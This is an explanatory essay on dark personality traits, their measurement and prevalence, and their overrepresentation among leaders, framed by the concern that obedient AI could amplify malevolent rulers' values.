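# Dark personality traits and the risk of amplifying the wrong people's values with AI

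## What are dark personality traits, and why would AI make them matter more?

Dark personality traits are those that involve disregarding or enjoying harm to other people. Everyone has them to some degree. The four that psychologists have studied most are psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, known together as the dark tetrad. The older term "dark triad" leaves out sadism. Malevolence is a broader term for any tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or fail to value it.

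Most research on these traits concerns crime, mental health and behaviour at work. The connection with AI is more recent. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argued that people with strong dark traits could do far more damage with advanced technology than they have without it, and that keeping them from power deserves attention as a separate problem. Judging that argument requires knowing what the traits are, because a person who barely notices suffering and a person who seeks it out would use the same power differently.

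### The four traits

Psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism are dark personality traits that would show up differently in an office where two people want the same promotion. Psychopathy combines callousness, meaning little empathy or guilt, with manipulation, boldness and often impulsive or antisocial behaviour. A candidate high in psychopathy might blame a colleague for his own accounting error and be untroubled when she loses her job. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration. A narcissistic candidate might have a junior analyst transferred for correcting him in front of the board. Machiavellianism is the calculated use of other people for one's own ends, with indifference to whether that is right. A Machiavellian candidate might befriend her rival, learn that he drinks, and let it slip to the boss the week before the decision. Sadism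 is pleasure in other people's suffering. A sadistic colleague might forward the loser's tearful email around the office because he enjoys it, even if he doesn't want the promotion himself.

Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, suggest that people high in psychopathy may hardly notice the harm they do, that Machiavellian people notice it but don't care, and that sadists find the harm itself rewarding. Narcissism fits this scheme less well because part of it is a desire for admiration, which need not hurt anyone.

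*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) tested whether sadism exists among ordinary people by offering 71 psychology students a choice of unpleasant jobs: killing live pill bugs in a modified coffee grinder, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring ice water. The bugs had names, and a hidden barrier kept them from the blades. About 27% of the students chose to do the killing. In an analysis that adjusted for the other three dark traits, gender and fear of bugs, the odds of that choice roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in a student's sadism score. The effect was not statistically significant without the adjustment for gender and fear of bugs.

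In a second experiment, students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent who never attacked them, and could punish him with blasts of white noise. When blasting took no effort, sadism and psychopathy each predicted how hard the students blasted. Another group had to count letters in a few paragraphs of nonsense text before every blast, and sadism was the only one of the four traits independently linked to how often they did this to blast him. In this research, willingness to work to hurt someone distinguishes sadism from the other traits, but this is also the weakest of the results, because it comes from 39 students and missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .08).

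Later work supports this. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, participants read short descriptions of harm, and those with higher everyday-sadism scores reported being more willing to inflict something similar (correlations of 0.37 for emotional harm and 0.44 for harm in general). Sadism scores were less strongly correlated with reported pleasure (0.13 and 0.22).

### Spite and vengefulness

Economists and biologists use "spite" in a narrow sense, to mean harming oneself in order to harm someone else. Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, give the example of a player who would rather have $4 while the other gets $1 than have $5 each. They also describe a 1996 experiment in which a stranger offered participants $2 out of $20. A participant who refused got $1, and the stranger got nothing. When participants knew the total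 and believed the stranger knew about their $1 fallback, over a third refused, giving up $1 to deprive the stranger of $18.

Vengefulness is a tendency to respond to a perceived wrong with harm. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core* (Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig, 2023) quotes a typical questionnaire item: "I don't just get mad. I get even."

A sadist enjoys the victim's pain and needs neither a grievance nor a sacrifice. A spiteful person accepts a loss to harm someone and may get no pleasure from the result, and a vengeful person believes that the victim started it. But it is often impossible to tell the three apart by behaviour alone. Anger strongly predicted who turned down the $2, so some of those refusals may have been revenge for an insulting offer. And the students who counted letters in order to blast an innocent opponent were spiteful by the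 economists' definition, because they took on extra work to do harm. The motive still matters for guessing what someone will do next, because vengeance can in principle be complete, whereas a sadist has no such stopping point.

### A common factor, and a matter of degree

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* compares this to Charles Spearman's discovery, about a century ago, that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on other kinds. Spearman inferred a general factor of intelligence from this pattern, and researchers infer a dark factor, or D, in the same way. They ask many people questions about many dark traits, then fit a statistical model in which each answer reflects one tendency common to all the questions and another specific to the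 trait the question is about. D is the common tendency.

Moshagen and colleagues define D as a general tendency to pursue one's own advantage while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", where disutility means any harm or loss, such as lost money, pain or humiliation. By their definition, the person also holds beliefs that justify the behaviour, for instance that life is a jungle or that stupid people deserve exploitation, so someone high in D may not think of himself as a villain.

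Horsten and colleagues tested how much D depends on which traits go into the calculation. They had 1,676 participants from a German online panel answer questions on 16 traits and computed the common factor for 63,002 combinations of them. Almost any six traits gave nearly the same result as all sixteen. The dark tetrad did worse than a typical set of four, correlating at 0.85 with the full factor against a median of 0.90, probably because its narcissism scale measures the wish for admiration more than hostility. The tetrad is therefore a usable but imperfect substitute for D.

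It is harder to settle whether D is a real disposition that produces the separate traits or just a summary of their overlap. Moshagen and colleagues favour the first reading, noting that D scores predicted people's dark traits four years later. Some psychologists think older concepts explain the overlap better. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* describes their view that the common core is mostly low Honesty-Humility or low Agreeableness, two dimensions from standard models of personality. For anyone worried about power, the name matters little, since the traits tend to occur together either way. A more serious limitation is that a single D score combines indifference and cruelty.

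Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, although the word "psychopath" implies a separate kind of person. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues (2014) report that this is what taxometric studies suggest. These studies test statistically whether scores fall into distinct groups or spread along a line. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* still calls the question controversial but describes growing support for the same view, partly because psychopathy corresponds to ordinary personality traits. A cut-off for psychopathy is therefore a convention, like a cut-off for being tall, and the number of people beyond it depends on the questionnaire and on where one draws the line.

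Althaus and Baumann also assume that these traits lie on a continuum. Many people flatter their superiors or enjoy seeing a political opponent suffer a small mishap, but very few would enjoy watching torture. They reserve the word "malevolent" for people who clearly show very high levels of at least some of the four traits.

### The two sides of psychopathy

Psychopathy has two sides that can come apart. In the classical account, which *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* sets out, one side consists of superficial charm, manipulation, callousness and a lack of remorse, and the other of impulsivity, poor control over one's behaviour and repeated offending. The sides correlate, but a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Some studies that *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* reviews link impulsivity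 mainly to the antisocial side, with a weak or even inverse relation to the callous one. (Researchers still disagree about the number of parts. *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* counts four, one of them boldness, which means fearlessness, social dominance and self-assurance.)

Althaus and Baumann think that people who are callous but not impulsive are probably more dangerous than people who are both. Callous people who lash out and break the law on a whim tend to get convicted and make enemies long before they get near high office. Those who can wait, stay pleasant and stick to a ten-year plan usually avoid this. They also have no reason to see a therapist and rarely appear in the prison samples behind much of the research, so psychologists know less about them.

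There is some evidence that psychopathic people can be self-disciplined and successful. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described a survey whose respondents rated a successful psychopath they had known personally. The people they described matched the textbook psychopath, except that they were competent, orderly and self-disciplined. But the respondents had picked them for being successful, which made that finding rather likely from the start. The Neuroscience News article *Not all psychopaths are violent. Study reveals why some are 'successful' instead* reported on a study that followed 1,354 young offenders for seven years. Those who began with higher psychopathy showed steeper gains in self-control, especially if they went on to reoffend less. So psychopathic people can learn restraint, although "success" in that study meant fewer new offences, which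 is very different from running a country.

Callousness doesn't seem to help a career by itself. *Aspects of psychopathic personality relate to lower subjective and objective professional success* links coldheartedness to lower objective success at work. There is still reason to worry about callous people gaining power if some of them are patient enough to get it.

### One obedient AI, two people

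Suppose the governor of a province has a highly competent AI system that does exactly what she asks and has no aims of its own. After a failed uprising, she tells it to list everyone who took part, so that she can offer them an amnesty and find out why they rebelled. When she loses office, the system is just as useful to her successor, who asks for the same list so that he can torture the rebels and jail their families.

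In both cases the system is intent-aligned, meaning it does whatever the people directing it want. Amplification means giving someone's values the reach of very capable AI, and here the system amplifies first the governor's values and then her successor's. Without the AI, the successor would need informers, clerks and jailers, some of whom would refuse, warn the victims or deliberately work slowly. A system trained to refuse cruel orders could also stop him, but it would no longer be purely intent-aligned with him, and its developers' values would also affect the outcome.

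Two terms describe the worst things that could follow. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the good the future could hold. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Permanent world rule by a sadist could be both an existential catastrophe and a source of suffering on that scale, while painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe without much suffering.

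### The argument of Althaus and Baumann

Althaus and Baumann first observe that people with strong dark traits often reach power, as several twentieth-century dictators did. They suspect that such people are also overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. They then propose that malevolent leaders make the world more dangerous through war, extremism, reckless decisions in a crisis and arms races over AI.

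Advanced AI adds more specific dangers. A leader who likes taking risks may ignore warning signs in an AI project and deploy a system with goals nobody intended. A leader who is comfortable making threats may turn a dispute into a catastrophe. A sadist could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. As an extreme case, Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically any intellectual work a human can) and mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a mind onto a computer. Such a ruler could live on indefinitely, with nobody left to restrain him. They conclude that keeping malevolent people from power is valuable on almost any moral view.

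Better alignment techniques would reduce the danger from a reckless project leader, which comes from intent alignment failing. An immortal dictator is dangerous because his AI does what he intends, so the same techniques would do nothing about that danger, or would even make it worse by giving him a tool he can rely on.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that links malevolent leaders to the general risk factors "fairly weak", and admit that historians may see dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also think that fanatical ideologies have plausibly shaped history much more than leaders' personalities have. They work on personality anyway, partly because very few people do, while tens of millions already oppose dangerous ideologies or work for political stability. That is a reason to expect an extra researcher to be useful, but it doesn't show how big the problem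 is. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also finds the size of the problem unclear compared with others.

Althaus and Baumann's argument implies that it matters which humans an AI serves. In an average over eight billion people, the few who would enjoy torture have almost no influence, but if one person directs the system, the outcome depends heavily on who that person is. People discussing AI and values often consider humanity as a whole instead, asking whether human values in general are good enough that an AI which faithfully carried out humanity's wishes would produce a good world.

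The average person's values could still be bad. Althaus and Baumann themselves attribute many of the world's biggest problems mainly to incompetence, irrationality, indifference and coordination failures. If these would also cause most of the harm that powerful AI might do, replacing every sadist in power with an ordinary person would leave most of it in place, though the replacement would help enormously if the main cause were cruelty and contempt at the top. The two cases aren't sharply distinct, because malevolence includes failing to value the well-being of others, and most people fail to value the well-being of at least some others.

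## How are these traits measured, and how common are they?

Psychologists measure these traits by interviewing people, giving them questionnaires or watching how they behave in a laboratory, because no blood test or brain scan can show whether someone is a psychopath. Each method yields a score, and researchers have to decide how high it must be before a person counts as a psychopath or a narcissist. Published rates of psychopathy outside prisons and clinics range from 0% to 21%, partly because researchers have set that cutoff differently.

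### What a cut-off does

Scores on many psychological scales roughly follow the normal curve, the bell shape that also describes adult height. Most people score near the middle, and the number of people falls quickly towards either end. Statisticians express distance from the average in standard deviations. If a cut-off lies z standard deviations above the average, the share of people above it is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share below it.

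| Cut-off above the average | Share of people beyond it | Among a million adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | about 159,000 |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 6.7% | about 67,000 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | about 23,000 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | about 1,350 |

Lowering the cut-off from 2 standard deviations to 1.5 raises the measured prevalence from 2.3% to 6.7%, or by about 44,000 people per million, even though no one's traits have changed.

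Many questionnaires convert raw answers into T-scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Among the 15 studies that *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* brings together, some researchers counted people as psychopathic if they had a T-score above 70, and one team used a cut-off of 65. If the people tested resemble those who supplied the norms, a cut-off like this nearly fixes the result in advance, because about 2.3% will score above 70 however kind or cruel the population is as a whole. The method can be used to compare groups, but it can't show how many people are dangerous.

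Real scores need not follow the curve, though there is some evidence that they do. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 289 people, a sample meant to mirror the US adult population. Their questionnaire, the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, has separate scales for boldness, meanness and disinhibition, and the total scores followed a normal distribution. But a sample of that size should contain only six or seven people more than two standard deviations above the average, and probably nobody beyond three, so the study provides little evidence about the far end of the curve, where the most worrying people would be.

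### Psychopathy

Many researchers regard the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, as the best measure of psychopathy. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads the available files and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. The items include lack of remorse, superficial charm and pathological lying. The maximum total is 40, and the usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, though some researchers use 25 to pick out a milder, "subclinical" level. A shorter screening version, the PCL:SV, has 12 items and doesn't require files. Its usual cut-offs are 18 for psychopathy and 13 for the subclinical level.

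The checklist draws heavily on the work of the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who described psychopathy in the 1940s and thought that some psychopaths never commit a crime. But Robert Hare, the psychologist who developed it, worked with prisoners, and three of his items concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes. Anyone who scores zero on all three needs 30 of the remaining 34 points to count as a psychopath. So the PCL-R is badly suited to finding the callous but patient people whom Althaus and Baumann consider most dangerous. Berluti and colleagues found that boldness and disinhibition were associated with criminal behaviour in their sample but meanness wasn't, which suggests that a clean record is weak evidence that someone isn't callous.

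Questionnaires are much cheaper. On the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, people rate how much they agree with statements such as that losers deserve no concern, or that anything is right if one can get away with it. Two of the teams in the meta-analysis counted students as psychopathic if they agreed at least mildly (3 or more on a scale of 1 to 4) with 8 of the 16 statements about callousness and manipulation.

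*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* pools 16 samples with 11,497 people in total. The estimates differ greatly by instrument and by the kind of people tested:

| Group of studies | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or one of its versions | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
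| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |

The overall figure of 4.5% is a poor estimate for the general public. Seven of the 16 samples were university students, who had a high rate, and three came from workplaces, where the rate was higher still (the next section covers managers). It is hard to tell how much of the students' high rate reflects the students themselves rather than the way they were measured, because most of them filled in questionnaires, some of which had very lenient cut-offs.

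The PCL-R figure has a wide interval because it comes from very few samples. One of them consisted of 224 Canadian men without borderline or antisocial personality disorder. Antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis for people who persistently violate others' rights, overlaps heavily with what the PCL-R measures, so excluding men with it probably removed most of those who might have scored 30.

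The most useful sample is probably from *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), because the researchers set out to represent the whole population. They used the PCL:SV to assess 638 people aged 16 to 74 in households in England, Wales and Scotland. Only 0.6% (95% interval 0.2 to 1.6%) reached the lenient cut-off of 13 points. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) gave 682 adults a general personality test and tried six definitions of psychopathy, each of which required several extreme traits at once. The rates were low under all six.

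On this evidence, about 1% of adults, or perhaps 2%, would count as psychopaths under a strict definition. The true figure could be higher, because interviewers who visit people at home may miss some cases. They mostly have to rely on what people tell them, whereas prison assessors can check a prisoner's account against his file.

Questionnaires seem to pick up something relevant despite their lenient cut-offs. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* reports on people recruited from the general public who scored above the 95th percentile on the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure. Social discounting is the rate at which someone's concern for other people falls as those people become more distant, from a close friend to a stranger, and it was higher among the high scorers. That is close to what malevolence means here. But the 95th percentile is another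 conventional cut-off, and 5% of people are above it by definition.

### Narcissistic personality disorder

*Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (Gawda, 2026) lists the nine criteria psychiatrists use to diagnose narcissistic personality disorder (NPD): a grandiose sense of self-importance, fantasies of unlimited success or power, a belief in being special, a need for excessive admiration, a sense of entitlement, exploitation of others, lack of empathy, envy, and arrogance. A diagnosis requires any five, so a person can qualify on the first five alone, without exploiting anyone or lacking empathy. Some people with NPD are vain and tiring but not dangerous to others.

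The most-quoted prevalence figure for NPD, 6.2%, comes from an American survey on alcohol use and mental health, which Stinson, Dawson and colleagues (2008) analysed in *Prevalence, Correlates, Disability, and Comorbidity of DSM-IV Narcissistic Personality Disorder*. In 2004 and 2005, trained interviewers without clinical qualifications asked 34,653 adults 18 questions about how they had felt or acted for most of their lives. People received the diagnosis if they met at least five criteria and at least one of these had caused them trouble at work or with other people.

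Trull, Jahng and colleagues (2010), in *Revised NESARC personality disorder diagnoses*, reanalyzed data from the same survey, counting a criterion only if it was associated with significant distress or impairment. Under this stricter rule, the share of people with any personality disorder fell from 21.5% to 9.1%. Gawda reports that the rate of NPD fell to 1%.

A surgeon might think he is a genius, demand constant praise, expect special treatment, exploit junior doctors and envy his rivals. He once lost a job because of his demands for praise, but the other four habits have never caused him a problem. He has NPD under the rule that Stinson and colleagues used, but under the rule of Trull and colleagues he meets only one criterion and needs five. The interviews were fairly reliable. When interviewers questioned people a second time, agreement on NPD was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.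 So sloppy interviewing doesn't explain why one survey produces two such different rates.

The stricter figure fits better with other research. *The global epidemiology of personality disorder*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, leaves out self-report questionnaires and unrepresentative samples. It estimates that 5.2% of people in high-income countries and 4.1% in poorer ones have a personality disorder of any kind at age 43. NPD is one of these disorders and can't be more common than all of them combined, so the 6.2% figure must come at least partly from a looser way of counting. An earlier pooled estimate for NPD alone was 1.9% (95% interval 0.1% to 5.6%), and it already used the stricter American figure.

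The stricter rule is less suited to judging who might misuse power, though, because it leaves out people whose narcissism has never caused them any difficulty. A minister whose grandiosity has helped his career may be more dangerous to others than a patient who suffers from his own. A rate of 1% or 2% is therefore reasonable for the disorder but probably too low for the trait.

The diagnosis also seems less stable than it should be. The interviewers in the American survey asked about people's whole lives, yet 9.4% of those in their twenties qualified and only 3.2% of those aged 65 or older. Many people may mellow and then forget or reinterpret how they used to be. That seems more likely than later generations being more narcissistic, since Gawda finds no increase in NPD between the 1980s and 2020, at least in the United States, the only country with enough data.

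Comparisons between countries are weaker still. Gawda lists rates of 0.8% in Oslo, 2.0% in Austria and 3.5% in Germany, and no cases among 626 people in Britain. For prisoners, her figures run from 0.1% in Egypt to 68.8% in Kenya. National character can hardly explain a gap that wide, so at least one of these figures reflects the test used more than the prisoners' traits.

### Sadism and the wish to make people suffer

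No comparable estimate exists for sadism, because researchers haven't agreed on a threshold for everyday sadism and have rarely studied it in representative samples. Many of the studies listed in *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a 2026 review, were of sexual offenders or prison inmates, and others were of students.

Experiments can show that some ordinary people will do something cruel, but not how many people are sadists. In the experiment by Buckels and colleagues, some of the students who chose to put pill bugs in the grinder may have just disliked the other jobs more, and presumably far fewer would have chosen it if the alternatives had been pleasant. Researchers in the Netherlands later used the bug grinder with 120 men from the general community, which extends the method beyond psychology students, but choosing to kill bugs is still very different from choosing to hurt people.

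Questionnaires have reached far more people. Moshagen and colleagues measure D, the general factor behind the dark traits, with 70 statements (the D70) or a short version with 16 (the D16). People mark how much they agree with each statement from 1 to 5. Some statements are ruthless, such as "It's wise to keep track of information that you can use against people later." Others are kind, such as "Most people deserve respect", and agreeing with these lowers the score. The D score is the average, so a person who agrees with every ruthless statement and disagrees with every kind one, but never strongly, gets a 4. About 3% of visitors to the public website that offers the test score 4 or higher.

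The largest public dataset for the D16 contains the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Here are some of the raw percentages, without any weighting to match national populations:

| Statement (partly paraphrased) | Dark answer | Strongly | Strongly or moderately |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I had to go to hell too | Agree | 6.4% | 16.7% |
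| I would take a punch so that someone I dislike gets two | Agree | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| It is hard for me to see someone suffering | Disagree | 3.8% | 11.4% |

The 16.7% figure for the first statement is surprisingly high, possibly because some people didn't read the question properly. If 10% of respondents clicked at random, they would contribute 4 percentage points, because two of the five options count as agreement. The rate among the attentive 90% would then be (16.7 − 4) / 0.9, or about 14%. Careless answers could account for most of the result only if a very large share of people answered carelessly.

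Random clicking distorts the rarest answers much more. 3.6% of respondents strongly deny that hurting others would make them uncomfortable. If the same 10% of respondents clicked at random, the share among attentive people would be about 1.8%, and about half of the apparently callous group would be people who weren't paying attention. A hurried person who has just agreed with several nasty statements may also misread this one, not noticing that it is kind.

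Concealment, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Few people like to admit that they enjoy cruelty, even anonymously, and someone who wants a powerful job has a much stronger reason to lie. Others exaggerate for fun or to seem tough. Concealment is probably more common than exaggeration, but nobody has measured by how much, so 16.7% is not a reliable minimum.

The respondents also may not resemble the rest of humanity. Visitors to the public website, for example, chose to take a test of their own dark side. For vengefulness, there is a better sample from Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. In 2021, around 12% of its respondents gave one of the top three answers on a seven-point scale to "I take revenge if I suffer a serious wrong." So a sizeable minority admits to wanting to hurt someone under some circumstances.

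The larger difficulty is that agreement with the hell statement is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify who the "some people" are. A mother might agree with the man who murdered her daughter in mind, and so might a man who fantasises about torturing strangers. By the previous section's definitions, her wish is vengeful and his is sadistic. The statement also describes spite, but the harm to oneself is imaginary for anyone who doesn't believe in hell. Agreeing with a statement is also easier than hurting someone, so people who agree might not act on it.

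The 16.7% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that many people would like at least somebody to suffer. It does not measure the prevalence of sadism, because it is weak evidence about how many people would act on the wish or extend it to those who have done them no harm. Asking respondents whom they had in mind would help more than collecting another 37,000 answers.

### Is D anything new?

Using D scores brings back the objection that D is little more than low Honesty-Humility or low Agreeableness. Honesty-Humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, and people who score low on it tend to flatter, cheat and feel entitled to more than others get. Agreeableness covers warmth, trust and willingness to cooperate. If nearly everyone who scores high on D also scores low on one of these older dimensions, a separate concept adds little. Some tests of Agreeableness also include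 modesty and straightforwardness, which overlap with Honesty-Humility, so a broad enough test of Agreeableness may cover most of what D covers.

Defenders of D can reply that their concept also covers deliberate harm and the beliefs people use to justify it. Neither greed nor a lack of warmth explains why someone would take a punch so that an enemy gets two. The overlap may also be less complete than it sounds. Even if D and Honesty-Humility correlated at −0.8, which would be very strong for psychology, they would share only 64% of their variation (0.8 squared), and the remaining 36% could matter.

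The best way to settle this would be to test whether D predicts harmful behaviour better than Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness do together. The test would have to be fair to the older scales, because a questionnaire that asks people whether they want to hurt others has an advantage in predicting who does. If D did better, that might show only that direct questions work better than indirect ones, which would be a good reason to use the D16 but not to believe that D is a separate disposition. If the critics are right, researchers could use the many existing studies of the older traits to learn about D.

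### Differences between sexes and countries

Men score higher than women on most of these measures. In the meta-analysis on psychopathy, the rate was 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women, and in the American survey, 7.7% of men and 4.8% of women met the looser criteria for NPD. The pattern also appears outside Western countries. *Dark Triad across cultures* covers 10,298 people in 18 cultures. Men had higher scores for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism in most of them, and the gaps were generally larger in Europe. *Structure of Dark Triad Dirty Dozen Across Eight World Regions* (2021), with 11,488 participants, reports a similar result for nearly all the traits. It also reports that the questionnaire measures the same traits in men and women, so the gap is probably not just an effect of the questions.

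Some of the gender gap in NPD may come from the diagnostic criteria. Green, Day and colleagues (2024), in *Gender bias in assessing narcissistic personality*, point out that the official criteria emphasise grandiosity, which fits masculine norms, over the insecure and easily wounded form of narcissism. Clinicians tend to give women with this insecure form a different diagnosis, such as borderline personality disorder.

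A modest difference in averages can produce a large difference at the extremes. If psychopathy scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both sexes, and the average for men is half a standard deviation higher, about 8% of men would score above a cut-off that 2.9% of women exceed. Most men and women would still have similar scores. The ratio grows as the cut-off rises, and at three standard deviations above the women's average, there would be between four and five men above the cut-off for every woman.

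A study by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and elsewhere compared D scores from 1.8 million people in 183 countries with data on corruption, inequality, poverty and violence from about 20 years earlier. People in places with worse conditions had higher D scores on average, according to the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*. In a second account of the study, the University of Copenhagen (2025) lists Indonesia and Mexico among the countries with higher scores, and Denmark and New Zealand among those with lower scores. Within the United States, Louisiana and Nevada score higher than Utah and Vermont.

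The researchers call the relation moderate and suggest that harsh conditions help shape people's character. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. In a corrupt country, it may be prudent to keep track of information to use against people, and someone who says so isn't necessarily more callous than a Dane who has never had to think about it. The people who take online personality tests may also differ from the general population in different ways in Indonesia than in Denmark.

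These traits vary much less between countries than within them. In *Dark Triad across cultures*, culture accounted for 6% to 16% of the variation in the three traits. The rest was variation among people of the same culture, so even a country with a low average will have many people with very high scores.

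## Are dark traits more common among people in power?

Dark traits seem to be somewhat more common among leaders, but most of the measured differences are small. The evidence is strongest for narcissism, weaker and less consistent for psychopathy, and very limited for sadism. Most of the studies concern middle managers, students in discussion groups or candidates for regional parliaments, so applying them to a president or the head of an AI company takes some guesswork.

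### Managers and executives

Althaus and Baumann cite three studies when they suggest that malevolent people might be overrepresented among business leaders. The best known is *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). Paul Babiak consulted for seven companies in the United States that had picked 203 people for management training. He scored each of them on the PCL-R, using personnel files, his own meetings with them, and conversations with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. Eight people, or 3.9%, reached the usual cut-off of 30, compared with about 15% of male offenders.

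To compare the managers with the public, the researchers converted the managers' scores to the scale of the shorter screening version. On that scale, 5.9% of the managers reached the lenient cut-off of 13, compared with 1.2% of an American community sample and 0.6% of the British household survey from the previous section. Yet the average manager scored slightly lower than the average member of the public, 2.17 points against 2.67. Four-fifths of the managers had almost no psychopathic traits, and a handful had a great many.

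The estimate rests on only eight people, so even if the 203 managers had been a random sample, which they weren't, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Babiak was also the only rater, and he already had an interest in problem employees. He could ask subordinates what a person was like, while the interviewers in the British survey mostly had to rely on what people told them. He also left out two items about criminal history and scaled up the rest, so a clean record didn't lower anyone's score. All of this could make managers look more psychopathic than the public even if they weren't.

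Across all 203 participants in Babiak's study, the correlation between psychopathy score on the PCL-R and rank was 0.02, which is practically zero. The Psychologist nevertheless reported that the high scorers tended to hold higher positions, and of the nine people with 25 points or more, two were vice-presidents and two were directors. *Leaders without ethics in global business* (Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin, 2010) did find more psychopathy at senior levels, in a survey of 346 white-collar workers. Babiak's assessments were much more thorough than a survey, so his result probably deserves more weight, though 45 of his participants didn't manage anyone.

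The meta-analysis of psychopathy in the general adult population gives a rate of 12.9% for managers, executives and some other professional groups, more than three times the rate Babiak found with the PCL-R. That figure comes from only three samples. Instruments other than the PCL-R also tend to give higher rates, so 12.9% probably overstates how many managers would count as psychopaths under a strict definition.

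Executives who have done enormous damage don't necessarily meet the diagnostic threshold for psychopathy. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes an assessment of six chief executives involved in some of the largest frauds in history. Their PCL-R scores were above the population average but too low for a diagnosis.

### The claim that one in five executives is a psychopath

The claim that one in five CEOs are psychopaths goes back to a talk in September 2016. Nathan Brooks, then a doctoral student at Bond University in Australia, told a congress of psychologists in Melbourne that 21% of 261 professionals in American supply-chain management had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits. The next day, HR Grapevine's *1 in 5 CEOs are psychopaths, claims report* (2016) described these professionals as chief executives, and many other outlets ran similar headlines. The Independent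 quotes Brooks as saying that his team had looked at around 1,000 people and that the supply-chain study was "the most interesting", so the famous figure came from a study the team had singled out from a larger body of work.

A week after the talk, Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, published a review article with the same message. The journal retracted it in June 2017 because of a few borrowed sentences, not its data (Retraction Watch, 2018), so the retraction doesn't show that the number was wrong. Fritzon said that she had mixed up pages from two theses on her desk and paraphrased another student's work, thinking it was Brooks's.

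Other reasons to doubt the claim are stronger. The 261 people came from one line of work, and most presumably weren't chief executives. The team was also developing its own questionnaire for finding psychopaths in companies. *Problem personalities in the workplace*, the chapter that introduces it, concedes that very little research had tested whether psychopathy is an advantage in business.

The headlines prompted researchers in Iowa and Alabama to review the literature. One of them, Marcus Credé, told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite. According to Moguldom, a well-known business psychologist still repeated the 20% figure in a 2019 column, while Simon Croom, a member of the original team, gave 12% for senior people in companies in 2021. Croom (2021) wants businesses to stop glorifying the traits that psychopaths excel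 at, which may be good advice even if the 20% figure is wrong.

### Becoming a leader and being a good one

Psychologists distinguish leadership emergence (whether other people see or choose someone as a leader) from leadership effectiveness (how well that person leads). A trait can help with one but not the other.

The best source on psychopathy is *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019), a review that combined 92 samples. It found that psychopathy had a weak positive correlation with leadership emergence (becoming a leader or being seen as one) and a weak negative correlation with leaders' effectiveness. The correlation with transformational leadership, a style based on inspiring followers and helping them develop, was moderately negative. The link with emergence also depends on how emergence is measured. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the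 Dark Triad* found that psychopathy was associated with the number of leadership positions people had held but not with their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders.

The results differ by sex. Men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and received slightly better ratings in that role. Among women, these tendencies had almost no relation to emerging as a leader and were associated with worse ratings. Peter Harms, one of the researchers, concludes that women are penalised for behaviour that men get away with.

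*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) did the same for narcissism. In 18 samples with 3,131 people, the correlation between narcissism and leadership emergence was 0.12, or 0.16 after a correction for imprecise measurement. For effectiveness, in 32 samples with 5,593 people, the corrected correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with effectiveness was 0.29 when leaders rated themselves and 0.04 when their supervisors rated them.

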